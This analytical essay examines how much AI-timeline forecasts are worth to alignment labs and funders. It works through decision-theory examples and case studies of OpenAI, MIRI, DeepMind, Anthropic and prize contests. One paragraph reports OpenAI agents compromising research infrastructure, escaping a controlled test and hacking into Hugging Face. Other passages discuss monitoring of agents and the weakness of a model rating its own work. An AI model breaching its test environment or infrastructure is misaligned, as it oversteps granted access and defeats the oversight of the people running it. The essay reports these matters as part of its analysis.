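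An alignment lab may rank these unknowns differently. Suppose there is an even chance that the fast agenda speeds up AI capabilities, and that this spillover would cancel 20 units of its benefit. The fast agenda is then worth 40 on average, so the lab chooses the slow one and expects 45. If it learned that there was no spillover, it would choose the fast agenda and get 50, a gain of 5. There is an even chance of learning this, so perfect knowledge of spillover is worth 2.5 units. A larger harm would not raise that figure, because the lab already avoids the fast agenda when it is unsure about spillover. The 80% date forecast is still worth 11. It is worth more to this lab because choosing the wrong agenda for the arrival date loses 40 or 50 units, while choosing the slow agenda when there is no spillover loses only 5.

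### Which design comes first

Wentworth would rather have forecasters study which architecture (basic design) will take off first, or at least what properties it will have, than study the arrival date.

The answer matters most to labs that study how transformers work internally. Daniel Paleka thought the superposition hypothesis was the only insight from Anthropic's 2022 interpretability papers that had a chance of applying to other designs. It holds that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by letting the concepts overlap.

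Suppose a lab is choosing between interpretability tools for transformers and methods for monitoring an AI's behaviour from outside. The tools are worth 70 units if the first dangerous AI is a transformer and 10 if it isn't, while the monitoring methods are worth 40 either way. The tools are therefore the better choice if the chance of a transformer is above 50%. The lab puts the chance at 60%, so it builds the tools, with an expected value of 46 units.

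The arrival date is evidence about the design. Suppose the lab again thinks the milestone is equally likely to come soon or late, and the chance of a transformer is 90% if it comes soon and 30% if it comes late. We can then calculate how much a forecast of the date and a forecast of the design are each worth for the same decision.

| What the lab learns | Value |
|---|---|
| The design, for certain | 12 |
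| A design forecast that is right 80% of the time | 6 |
| The date, for certain | 6 |
| A date forecast that is right 80% of the time | 2.4 |

Knowing the arrival date for certain is worth no more than a fairly good forecast of the design. A design forecaster needs to be right only 68% of the time to be as useful as the date forecaster who is right 80% of the time. This supports Wentworth's view if the payoffs depend only on the design and somebody can forecast designs that well.

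The case is weaker for a lab that already feels sure. If it puts 90% on a transformer, and a forecaster who is right 80% of the time reports "something else", its confidence falls only to 69%. The lab still builds the tools, so the forecast is worth nothing. Many labs may be in that position in late 2026, when language models already do much of the work of AI research. But automated researchers might soon invent a different design, as Byrnes expects somebody to do eventually, and tools for transformers would then be useful only briefly. A forecast of what comes after language models could be worth more to these labs than a forecast of what comes first.

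Studying future designs risks the spillover that Thane Ruthenis described, but a lab can get some of the benefit with less risk by tracking the known factors behind a forecast. One commenter on Wentworth's post, ryan_b, would act on a forecast only if those factors were still on track. If a lab's forecast assumes that transformers will keep improving with more compute, the lab can check that assumption each year without looking for a better design.

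### When to wait for faster research

An arrival date could still be the most important unknown if it is the date when AI can do alignment research, because that date would affect both how much a lab can achieve per month and how many months it has left. A lab that expects research to become much faster soon might reasonably ask whether to start a long project now.

In 1999 Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, answered a similar question about computers. Suppose a calculation would take N months on a computer bought today, and computers at a given price double in speed every 18 months. If the buyer waits s months, the calculation finishes after

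s + N × 2^(−s/18)

months. Waiting delays the start but shortens the run. The total is smallest when one more month of waiting saves exactly one month of running, which happens at

s = T × ln(N ÷ T), where T = 18 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 26 months

If a calculation would take less than 26 months today, the formula gives a negative wait, so the buyer should start at once. If it would take longer, the buyer should wait until a new computer could do it in 26 months. For a 41.2-month calculation, the buyer would wait a year and finish in month 38, about three months sooner than by starting today.

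To apply this to alignment research, we replace the 18 months with the time AI takes to double the speed of the work. Nobody knows that figure, but The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives a doubling time of about four months for the length of tasks that AI can complete alone. Four months is probably too optimistic for the speed of research, because completing longer tasks isn't the same as working faster.

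A survey by METR (2026) suggests a much slower pace. Respondents estimated that AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 in March 2027. The increase from 1.3 to 2 implies a doubling time of 19 months, and the expected increase to 2.5 implies one of 37 months. METR gives some reasons to doubt the size of these self-reported estimates.

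| AI doubles research speed every | Start at once if the work takes less than | Best wait for a three-year project | Best wait for a ten-year agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 months | 11 months | 18 months |
| 12 months | 17 months | 13 months | 34 months |
| 19 months | 28 months | 7 months | 41 months |
| 37 months | 54 months | None | 43 months |

Under the formula, a lab should postpone a ten-year foundational agenda at all of these rates. The fast agenda takes about a year, so the lab should postpone it only at the four-month rate.

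The formula leaves out something important, though. The buyer in 1999 chose one computer and kept it until the calculation finished, whereas researchers can adopt a better model whenever one appears. If they do, and lose nothing by switching, a project that starts today takes

T × ln(1 + N ÷ T)

months. With a doubling time of 12 months, a ten-year agenda that starts today would finish in 36 months. If the lab waited 34 months and then stuck with the tools it had, it would finish in 51. As long as researchers can upgrade freely, starting today always gives the earliest finish.

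Gottbrath and colleagues' formula applies better when a lab can't upgrade, such as when it signs a three-year contract for people to label data by hand or builds its software around one model. The formula also assumes that progress continues at the same rate. *Simulations* (2012), which repeats the calculation for scientists planning large computer simulations, warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will eventually fail. If a lab waits for faster progress and the trend stops, it loses the time and gets no speed-up.

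Waiting usually saves staff time, so it makes sense when the staff have other work to do. Suppose a lab has a year of conceptual work that AI can't speed up and a year of experiments that AI speeds up, with the speed doubling every 12 months. If it does the experiments first, they take nine months and the programme takes 21. If it does the conceptual work first, the experiments take five months and the programme takes 17. The four months saved are an example of what a lab could gain by following Cotton-Barratt's advice to leave many experiments until later. The drawback is that the experiments' results arrive in month 17 instead of month nine, which could be too late if the milestone is two years away.

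### How much research AI already leads

The best-known measure of AI's role in research comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

"Led" means that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while a person supervised. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. The index has a weakness because the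 model being measured also did the rating, although people could check a sample of the ratings.

Two observations are too few to date full automation. The share would reach 90% around the end of 2027 if it kept rising by 25 percentage points every six months, but by about February 2027 if it followed an S-shaped curve through the same two figures. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd that falls between these dates. Todd projects that Claude will be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of the year.

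The share of work that AI leads also doesn't measure how fast research goes. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. AI help with the remaining work adds to that. Based on how much code Anthropic's staff merge, Kwa (2026) estimates that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output, though some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. AI progress speeds up by less than researchers do, because experiments still need compute. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that people would have to work about five times as fast for overall progress to double.

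METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure overall progress directly, and is the source of the estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its earlier rate. A small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The estimate falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions.

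For an alignment lab, the source of the speed-up matters as much as its size. According to a summary by Globaia, METR found that the speed-up comes mainly from AI helping researchers, and that AI can't yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. A lab whose staff use these tools can therefore get much of the benefit today, without waiting for an automated researcher.

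The assessment changed some people's minds. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy, set at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much. An alignment lab that had planned to change its agenda at that threshold would now have to decide whether it agrees with Cotra.

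### Reasons to start now

In Gan's model, one reason not to wait is that safety knowledge reduces the danger in every month after it is gained, so knowledge gained near the end protects very little. The probability of catastrophe is 57.7% when the regulator takes compute from customers at a steady rate, and 51.0% when the total loss to customers is the same but more of the safety research is done early. The best schedule starts with more than a third of compute in safety research and returns to 5% by the time AI has made half of the takeoff's capability gains.

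There is an exception if safety research becomes more productive fast enough. Gan's formula for the best timing implies that productivity would have to double about every nine months at the start of the takeoff, and faster later, to justify raising safety's compute relative to customers'. The survey's 19-month doubling time would be far too slow, though the four-month rate would be fast enough at first. The case for early work therefore depends on how quickly AI speeds up safety research, as does the wait-or-start calculation.

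Another reason to start is that someone has to check what the AI produces. Suppose people must spend two years checking and understanding the results of a ten-year agenda, and AI can speed up only the other eight years of work. With a doubling time of four months, a lab that waits for the best moment and then keeps the same tools would finish in 46 months. If AI could also take over the checking, and speed it up as much as the rest, the lab would finish in 23.

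AI can already do some of it. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can rerun the code behind a published paper and get the same results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the test 15 months later. AI's judgment is improving too. At difficult points in real research sessions, Claude's choice of the next step matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web.

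But an AI's checking is especially hard to trust in alignment research, since one purpose of the research is to find out whether the AI is trustworthy. The Decoder quotes Anthropic's concern that if AI builds its own successors, rare cases of misalignment could grow "more frequent but less understood". IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring systems already flag about 100,000 records of agents' activity each week and send only about 50 to people. Those reviewers are looking for dangerous behaviour, and judging whether a new theory of alignment is right would take much longer per case.

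A lab that waits for automated researchers may also have nobody able to supervise them, because newcomers need years of study before they can. People who work on a foundational problem now, even slowly, will be better at recognising an AI's wrong answers to it.

Before paying for a forecast of when AI will automate research, a lab could measure how much AI already speeds up its own. Every few months, it could randomly assign tasks to staff using either the newest model or last year's, then compare the total time taken, including time spent checking the model's work. Asking the staff would be cheaper but less reliable. In a May review of Anthropic's employee survey, METR (2026) criticised the small sample and question framing, and noted that people find it hard to judge such effects accurately. If the lab found that its experiments were getting much faster but its conceptual work was not,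 it should move more people to conceptual work now, while keeping enough on experiments to have something usable if AI automates research soon.

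## Alignment organisations that planned around a forecast

OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each said publicly when they expect powerful AI to arrive, and each has published a plan that refers to that expectation. Some of these plans have since succeeded or failed, so we can ask whether a better forecast would have made a difference.

### OpenAI's four-year deadline

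In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI much more intelligent than people. OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), that superintelligence seemed far off but could arrive "this decade". Its commitments were more precise than this loose forecast. The team would aim to solve the core technical problems within four years, by July 2027, and OpenAI would dedicate 20% of the compute it had already secured to the work. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team.

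OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to build an AI researcher of roughly human ability, then run it on vast amounts of compute to align stronger systems. They would train it on work too difficult for people to judge, using other AI systems to help evaluate the results. They would then search its behaviour and internal workings for problems, and deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether their methods detected the misalignment.

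OpenAI explained in a footnote that it aimed to align superintelligence, a harder target than ordinary AGI, because it was very unsure how fast the technology would develop. A plan like that doesn't need a precise forecast, because it is worth starting if there is a reasonable chance that superintelligence will arrive within several years of the deadline.

The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. Goldman (2024) reported that the company would merge the work into its wider research.

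*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team, who all said it never received anything close to the promised amount. OpenAI set the team's compute budget every quarter, and the company's leaders routinely refused requests for more. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

One of the six added that nobody had ever explained how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of it in the fourth. If OpenAI's computing capacity doubled every year, it would be eight times as large by July 2026. The team would then get 2.5% of the company's capacity under the most generous reading and about 0.6% under the 5% reading.

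Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost no compute by May 2024 without breaking its promise. The refused requests are therefore stronger evidence of a broken commitment than the missing 20%. Without a schedule, the promise was also of little use to researchers deciding which experiments they would have enough compute to run.

A better forecast probably wouldn't have saved the team. Five of Kahn's sources thought its access to compute had worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the shortage had existed from the start. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, also left OpenAI around this time because he had lost trust in its leaders. None of these explanations involves a changed view of when AGI would arrive.

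Later forecasts would have supported the team. Lifland and colleagues now expect an automated researcher in 2027, the year of the team's deadline. But OpenAI's leaders had already said publicly that superintelligence could arrive by 2030 and could cause human extinction, and they still turned down the team's requests. The problem was that leaders might not act on what they believed, and that possibility can halve a forecast's value even in the simple example of the fast and slow agendas.

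After the team ended, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach that Kahn characterises as more testing of models under development and less theory about future ones. This resembles a shift from the slow agenda to the fast one. They justified it by saying that empirical understanding helps show the way forward, which would be true at any date.

### Dates for an automated researcher

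In a livestream on 28 October 2025, OpenAI again gave specific dates: September 2026 for an AI research intern and March 2028 for an AI researcher. According to *Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research*, a LessWrong post with excerpts from the livestream, the company warned that it might be "completely wrong" about them.

The dates were partly forecasts and partly goals. The Information reported them as a "very specific prediction" by Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes Altman calling March 2028 a goal and saying the company would "define what that means". The difference matters when judging the result, because a company can meet its own goal by reassigning staff to it or by choosing a definition that is easy to meet.

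In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal on time. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By then, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 working days for every day its research staff worked. But eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI has not shown that this produces 3.1 times as much science. Experiments per researcher had reached a record, but the company's compute had also grown a lot.

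Over the previous six months, the agents had also needed human help at least once in more than half of their successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. This is compatible with OpenAI's definition, since interns need supervision, but how much supervision would be too much remains unclear. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in November, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models.

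OpenAI met its target by its own measure, on a question it helped to define and with resources it controlled, so this is weak evidence of its skill at forecasting dates it can't influence. The target was also only 11 months away, a range at which forecasters have often done fairly well. The March 2028 target was 29 months away when OpenAI announced it. It is now about 15 months away, within the 18 months in which Wentworth thinks alignment researchers should care about dates.

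There is some evidence that OpenAI acted on its expectations. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes Altman describing the two goals as the "core thrust of our research program". In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that he believes OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research by concentrating on it, but that the company chose not to prioritise this because automated AI research and automated alignment research felt more urgent.

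Pachocki also thinks that working towards AI that improves itself is the only way to stay at the frontier. OpenAI would have this competitive reason whether the automated researcher was due in 2028 or 2032, so its choice of programme isn't strong evidence that the date mattered. A more accurate forecast would probably have changed OpenAI's publicity more than its research.

OpenAI has changed its pace more visibly in response to events than to forecast dates. In July 2026 the company discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Engadget describes models escaping a controlled test and hacking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In August it further restricted its Astra model after early signs of dangerous hacking ability.

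In the week after those restrictions, the computing power used by Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the workloads that OpenAI analysed. Increased use by other models offset about 85% of the drop, so by these figures total use fell by only about 2%. A company that promises to slow down therefore has to specify what it will do with the compute it frees, just as OpenAI needed to specify when Superalignment would get its share.

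Pachocki believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that he has called for voluntary slowdowns and mandatory safety rules. The Superalignment team no longer exists, but OpenAI still pursues its central idea, which is to build an automated researcher and have it help with alignment. The new target date is eight months later than the original deadline. But in its September account of the project, OpenAI does not promise alignment any particular share of the compute.

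### The institute that stopped betting on research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit founded in 2000, is among the oldest groups working on alignment. It has changed strategy several times. From 2013 it focused on agent foundations, the mathematical study of systems that pursue goals. In 2017 it began a programme that involved more engineering.

MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported less concrete progress on that programme than expected and announced that the institute was scaling the work back. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), executive director Nate Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He and MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. They spent the next two years looking for a better plan.

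In January 2024 MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. The aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI more capable than people. According to its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI changed its priorities because it had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to a halt.

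The first reason was partly about timing. In a poll in autumn 2023, most of MIRI's researchers forecast how long it would take to reach AGI. The median was nine years and the mean 14.6, with one person at 52. Bourgon wrote that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of his colleagues more than they expected, and had made it seem more plausible that developers could build dangerous AGI with few or no new ideas. But he added that MIRI already had short timelines before that.

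Whether alignment research finishes in time also depends on how much work is left. Suppose AGI has the same chance of arriving each year until it does, and alignment research needs a fixed number of years to succeed. The table gives the chance that the research finishes before AGI arrives.

| Research still needed | Median AGI in 4 years | Median AGI in 9 years | Median AGI in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
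| 5 years | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| 10 years | 18% | 46% | 79% |
| 30 years | 0.6% | 10% | 50% |
| 60 years | Almost 0% | 1% | 25% |

MIRI's critics mostly disputed how much work alignment would take. One commenter on Bourgon's post thought technical alignment could be solved within ten years, because only 10 or 20 people had tried original approaches and conceptual progress can come suddenly, as it did with special relativity. Someone defending MIRI's strategy referred to the view that the solution was "very likely generations away". With MIRI's median timeline of nine years, ten years of work would have a 46% chance of finishing in time and 60 years of work a 1% chance, so the two sides could have accepted the same timeline and still chosen different strategies.

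Another commenter thought nobody could be so certain about the difficulty this far ahead. A MIRI staff member identified as Lisa also disagreed. She thought research was the institute's greater advantage in the medium to long term, and that it should do more technical work to support regulation, such as on safety standards. She expected more from influencing lab leaders than from winning substantial regulation within one to three years.

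Slow research progress seems to have mattered more to MIRI than the forecast date. MIRI scaled back its main research programme in 2020, about two years before ChatGPT appeared. According to Bourgon's post, Yudkowsky and Soares believe that people should not attempt technical alignment until they have found ways to enhance human intelligence. A few more years make little difference to someone who holds that view.

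In 2023, a better forecast of AGI would probably have confirmed MIRI's move. Many forecasters now expect powerful AI sooner than MIRI's researchers did then, which makes long research programmes look worse. A forecast of public opinion, however, could have changed MIRI's plans. Bourgon cited the unexpectedly good reception of Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*, statements by leading AI scientists, and a US Senate forum where senators took notes on the risk of disaster. If MIRI had foreseen this in 2020, it could have started preparing its campaign two years earlier. But public concern is hard to predict too, and several forecasts for 2025 greatly overestimated it.

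MIRI (2024) confirmed that it was prioritising policy, communications and technical governance research over technical alignment. A member of MIRI's communications team, replying to a post by Roko, said it had new teams for governance research and communications and was doing "much less" alignment research than before. The new strategy's success will depend on governments, which have not yet agreed to a halt.

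The failed research may still have been a good bet. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, one employee, speaking personally, called a research push in 2020 and 2021 "absolutely the right bet" even though it produced essentially nothing. That judgment is hard to check, because an ambitious project with a small chance of success will usually fail even if it was worth trying.

### DeepMind's plan for any date

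In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They are highly uncertain about when it will arrive, but find it plausible that developers will build it by 2030.

Shah and colleagues conclude from this that their safety work should be "anytime", computer scientists' term for a method that can give a usable answer whenever it has to stop. If powerful AI arrived early, DeepMind would need to put its protections in place quickly. They therefore favour methods that fit easily into how developers already build models, such as using AI to help people supervise AI, and monitoring a model's actions to limit the harm it can do if training has failed to align it.

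The plan is close to the fast agenda, but we can't judge how strongly the date supports it when the date is described only as "plausible". By Ord's arithmetic, a project that needs five years must be 1.11 times as valuable as quick work to be worth choosing if the chance of arrival within those years is 10%, and twice as valuable if the chance is 50%. Both probabilities count as plausible, and many research projects would fall between those two value thresholds.

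Other assumptions support the same choice. Shah and colleagues expect developers to keep building AI by training large neural networks with growing amounts of compute and data. They also expect capabilities to improve without large sudden jumps as those inputs grow, which would let researchers test their methods on weaker models first. If both assumptions hold, much of DeepMind's work should remain useful even if AGI takes until 2040. But much of it could fail if AGI comes from a new design in 2029, even though the forecast date would be right.

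So DeepMind would probably gain more from a better forecast of the design than of the date, as Wentworth would expect. Even with no view about 2030, it would have reasons to prefer quick methods. Google already sells AI models and needs to make them safe, and product teams are easier to persuade when a method fits their existing process. The forecast may have settled the choice, or it may have been a good reason for work that DeepMind would have done anyway. The date in the plan is still more than three years away, so there is no outcome to judge yet.

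### Anthropic's portfolio

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) put the chance of broadly human-level AI within ten years at more than 10%. The company based this on the growth of computing power, and thought developers might use about 1,000 times as much for their largest models within five years.

But Anthropic organised its research around a different unknown, how difficult alignment would turn out to be. In the optimistic scenario, existing methods are already largely sufficient. In an intermediate one, preventing catastrophe takes a great deal of scientific and engineering work, but people can do it. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can reliably control AI more capable than people. Anthropic's job would then be to gather evidence of this and persuade the world not to build such systems.

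Anthropic didn't know which scenario was true, so it planned a portfolio of work that included developing better training methods, studying the inner workings of models, and testing for dangerous behaviour. Some of this work is valuable in more than one scenario. For instance, a test that finds a model deceiving its trainers helps improve the training if alignment is achievable, and helps make the case for stopping if it isn't.

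A date forecast affects what a lab should do in each scenario, but it doesn't help the lab tell which scenario it is in. In the intermediate scenario, whether the lab finishes the work might depend on how much time it has. In the pessimistic one, an early date leaves less time to warn governments. Anthropic could therefore use a better forecast to decide how fast to move, but alignment research would be more useful for deciding how to divide its portfolio.

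Anthropic's leaders later gave much earlier and more definite dates. Chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, Anthropic said it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, with systems that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. That period has begun but not ended. AI has made major discoveries in mathematics, but in August 2026 Claude led only about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development.

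Anthropic used the 2025 forecast to ask for government action, including stronger controls on chip exports and 50 gigawatts of additional power for AI by 2027. The submission shows that the company wanted officials to plan around the date, but it is little evidence of whether its alignment researchers used the date to choose a research agenda.

For its own decisions, Anthropic relies more on measurement. Its safety policy has included if-then commitments since 2023, and now also includes a threshold for faster AI progress, which Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed. Jared Kaplan's December 2026 essay is about measuring capabilities to pace development. A company that works this way still has to allow time to build its safeguards. It also has to trust the measurement, and METR's range for Anthropic's pace spans the threshold.

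### Acting on a forecast or citing one

The published forecasts are too vague to explain much of what the organisations did.

| Organisation and year | Expected timing | Probability given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Superintelligence this decade | None ("could") |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Automated researcher by March 2028 | None ("plausible") |
| MIRI, 2023 | AGI in nine years | Median of a staff poll |
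| DeepMind, 2025 | Powerful AI by 2030 | None ("plausible") |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Broadly human-level AI by 2033 | More than 10% |

None of these organisations stated a switching point, such as a probability below which it would choose different research. Without one, a reader can't tell whether the forecast led to the plan or the organisation found a forecast to support a plan it already had. Anthropic, for example, had been building large models for some time before it published *Core Views*. Its founders may well have held the same expectations when they started in 2021, but a document from 2023 can't establish that.

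A plan that mentions a forecast is weak evidence that the organisation acts on it, because an organisation that only cites forecasts would publish much the same plan. What the organisation does when the forecast changes is stronger evidence. Suppose a lab is equally likely to act on forecasts or only cite them. Suppose also that when its forecast date moves by several years, a lab that acts on forecasts has a 60% chance of moving staff or compute within a year, and a lab that only cites them has a 20% chance of doing so for other reasons. The probability that the lab acts on forecasts then rises from 50% to 75% if it moves staff or compute, and falls to 33% if it doesn't.

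MIRI moved its staff, but its research had also failed and public opinion had shifted, so the move doesn't isolate the effect of timing. OpenAI's decision not to prioritise mathematics is better evidence in one way, because the company gave up something it could have had and its chief scientist, Pachocki, named urgency as the reason. But he was also arguing that the next few years were critical, which gave him a reason to emphasise urgency. Budget papers from before the decision would be more convincing, especially if they compared several agendas and showed which one OpenAI would have picked if its forecast had been later.

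Four prominent cases also can't show how often planning around forecasts works. If it helped half of the organisations that tried it, four chosen at random would all fail to benefit about one time in 16. These four aren't a random sample either. They are well known and publish a lot, whereas a small lab that chose the wrong agenda and closed may have left no record. They also aren't independent, since former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic and the four organisations read each other's work. Most of the dates in their plans are still in the future.

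The large revisions to timelines in late 2026 offer a better test. Funders could ask alignment labs now how they divide staff and compute and what date forecast would make them change that division, then compare the answers with what the labs do over the next year. Anthropic's threshold is already part of such a record, because the company set it before METR published its estimate. If Anthropic accepts that it has crossed the threshold and moves researchers or delays a model as a result, that would be good evidence that the measurement affects its decisions.

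## What buyers of forecasts did with them

The labs that published forecasts did not name a probability that would change their plans. Some philanthropic funders have been more explicit, offering fixed sums for arguments that would change their minds about AI. They have also commissioned long reports on when AI will arrive and paid for forecasting tournaments and platforms. In several cases we can follow a forecast from its purchase to the decision it was meant to inform.

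### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic fund of Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange, offered prizes to anyone whose published analysis changed its forecasts about AI. The fund put the chance that developers would build AGI at 20% by 2043 and 60% by 2100. If they built it by 2070, the fund saw a 15% chance that losing control of it would cause an existential catastrophe. Moving one of these probabilities to a stated threshold would win $500,000, and a larger change to the 2043 or catastrophe probability would win $1.5 million.

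The last column shows how much the fund was offering for a given shift in its belief about 2043. It divides each prize by the number of times the odds would have to double or halve. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. They are a better unit than percentage points, because moving from 20% to 10% takes more evidence than moving from 55% to 45%.

| Probability of AGI by 2043 moves from 20% to | Prize | Price per percentage point | Price per doubling or halving of the odds |
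|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $500,000 | $50,000 | $427,000 |
| 45% | $500,000 | $20,000 | $292,000 |
| 3% | $1.5 million | $88,000 | $498,000 |
| 75% | $1.5 million | $27,000 | $418,000 |

The fund was therefore offering more for evidence that AGI was far away than for equally strong evidence that it was close. A funder about to spend heavily on AI might have good reason to do that, but the fund did not give one. It did say that it wanted large shifts because they would have much clearer consequences for its work. It would pay for smaller shifts only at its discretion, which fits the theory that a little information is often worth nothing.

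The prices look low, given that the fund expected better answers to change how it allocated hundreds of millions of dollars. If an argument redirected $100 million, a $500,000 prize would pay for itself as long as the money then did 0.5% more good. The fund would also pay the large prizes only if it changed its mind, whereas a hired forecaster charges either way. If it saw a 25% chance that its estimate for the 2043 question would fall to 10% and a 10% chance that it would rise to 45%, the expected cost of that question would be $175,000. It also promised at least $195,000 in smaller prizes if nobody reached a threshold.

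A funder that judges whether an argument has changed its mind may be reluctant to admit that it has, especially after spending tens of millions of dollars in the field. The fund planned to have a panel of superforecasters review the entries, and to pay at least $200,000 for an argument that the panel thought deserved a large prize but the fund had rejected.

The fund bought nothing, because FTX collapsed that November. The fund's staff resigned, and Nick Beckstead, whose personal probabilities the fund had used, wrote that it was very unlikely to pay the prizes. Even if the fund had survived, outsiders would have found it hard to check whether a winning argument had changed its grants, because it had stated what would change its beliefs but not what it would fund differently at a probability of 10% or 45%.

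In 2023, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) ran a smaller contest, partly so that people who had begun work for the first one could still use that work. It offered six prizes totaling $225,000 and set no probability thresholds for winning them. Judges gave two-thirds of the weight to how much an essay changed their beliefs and one-third to how well it clarified the concepts. The judges' own probabilities of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%, the same two figures at which the Future Fund would have paid $500,000. The judges, who were colleagues at one funder, therefore already disagreed by more than the shift that would have changed the Future Fund's approach.

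*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reported that the contest drew 135 entries. When a reader asked how Open Philanthropy's views had changed, Schukraft answered that the winning entries had not moved the judges "a ton". Ted Sanders, an entrant, noticed that five of the six winners were about the danger of AI rather than its timing. The sixth winner received $50,000 for arguing that interest rates would be higher if financial markets expected transformative AI within 30 years.

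We can't calculate what Open Philanthropy paid for a shift in belief, because we don't have the judges' probabilities from before and after. At the Future Fund's rate for halving the odds, $50,000 would have bought a move from 20% to a little under 19%. A move of that size is compatible with Schukraft's answer and far too small to change most grants. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained that nobody outside knew which points the judges had found useful, and he expected most of the effort to be wasted.

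### A report that confirmed an existing bet

Open Philanthropy had already produced a much larger forecast itself. In 2020 its researcher Ajeya Cotra drafted a report that used "biological anchors" to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. She estimated that the human brain performs roughly 10^15 operations a second and assumed that a transformative model would need about ten times that. She then estimated the computation needed to train such a model, added rougher estimates based on other biological comparisons, and forecast when somebody could afford the training. The median date was around 2050.

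Cotra told Filan (2021) that Open Philanthropy mostly wanted to know whether there was a convincing case that transformative AI could plausibly arrive within 10 to 20 years. If there was, it would spend more on AI relative to other causes and make more specific bets, because it could guess which companies and designs would matter. It had been betting on that possibility since 2016, when its co-founder Holden Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more.

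The report supported that bet, so it changed little. If Cotra had found no plausible route within 30 years, Open Philanthropy would have talked much less about AI and shifted towards slower work, such as programmes for high school students and long efforts to influence political parties.

A forecast that confirms a plan may still have been worth buying. Suppose Open Philanthropy had seen a one-in-ten chance that the report would rule out early AI, and that redirecting $50 million in response would have added $25 million in value. The report's expected value would have been $2.5 million, even though it would most likely have changed nothing. Open Philanthropy spent more than a year on each report of this kind, so the cost was mostly staff time.

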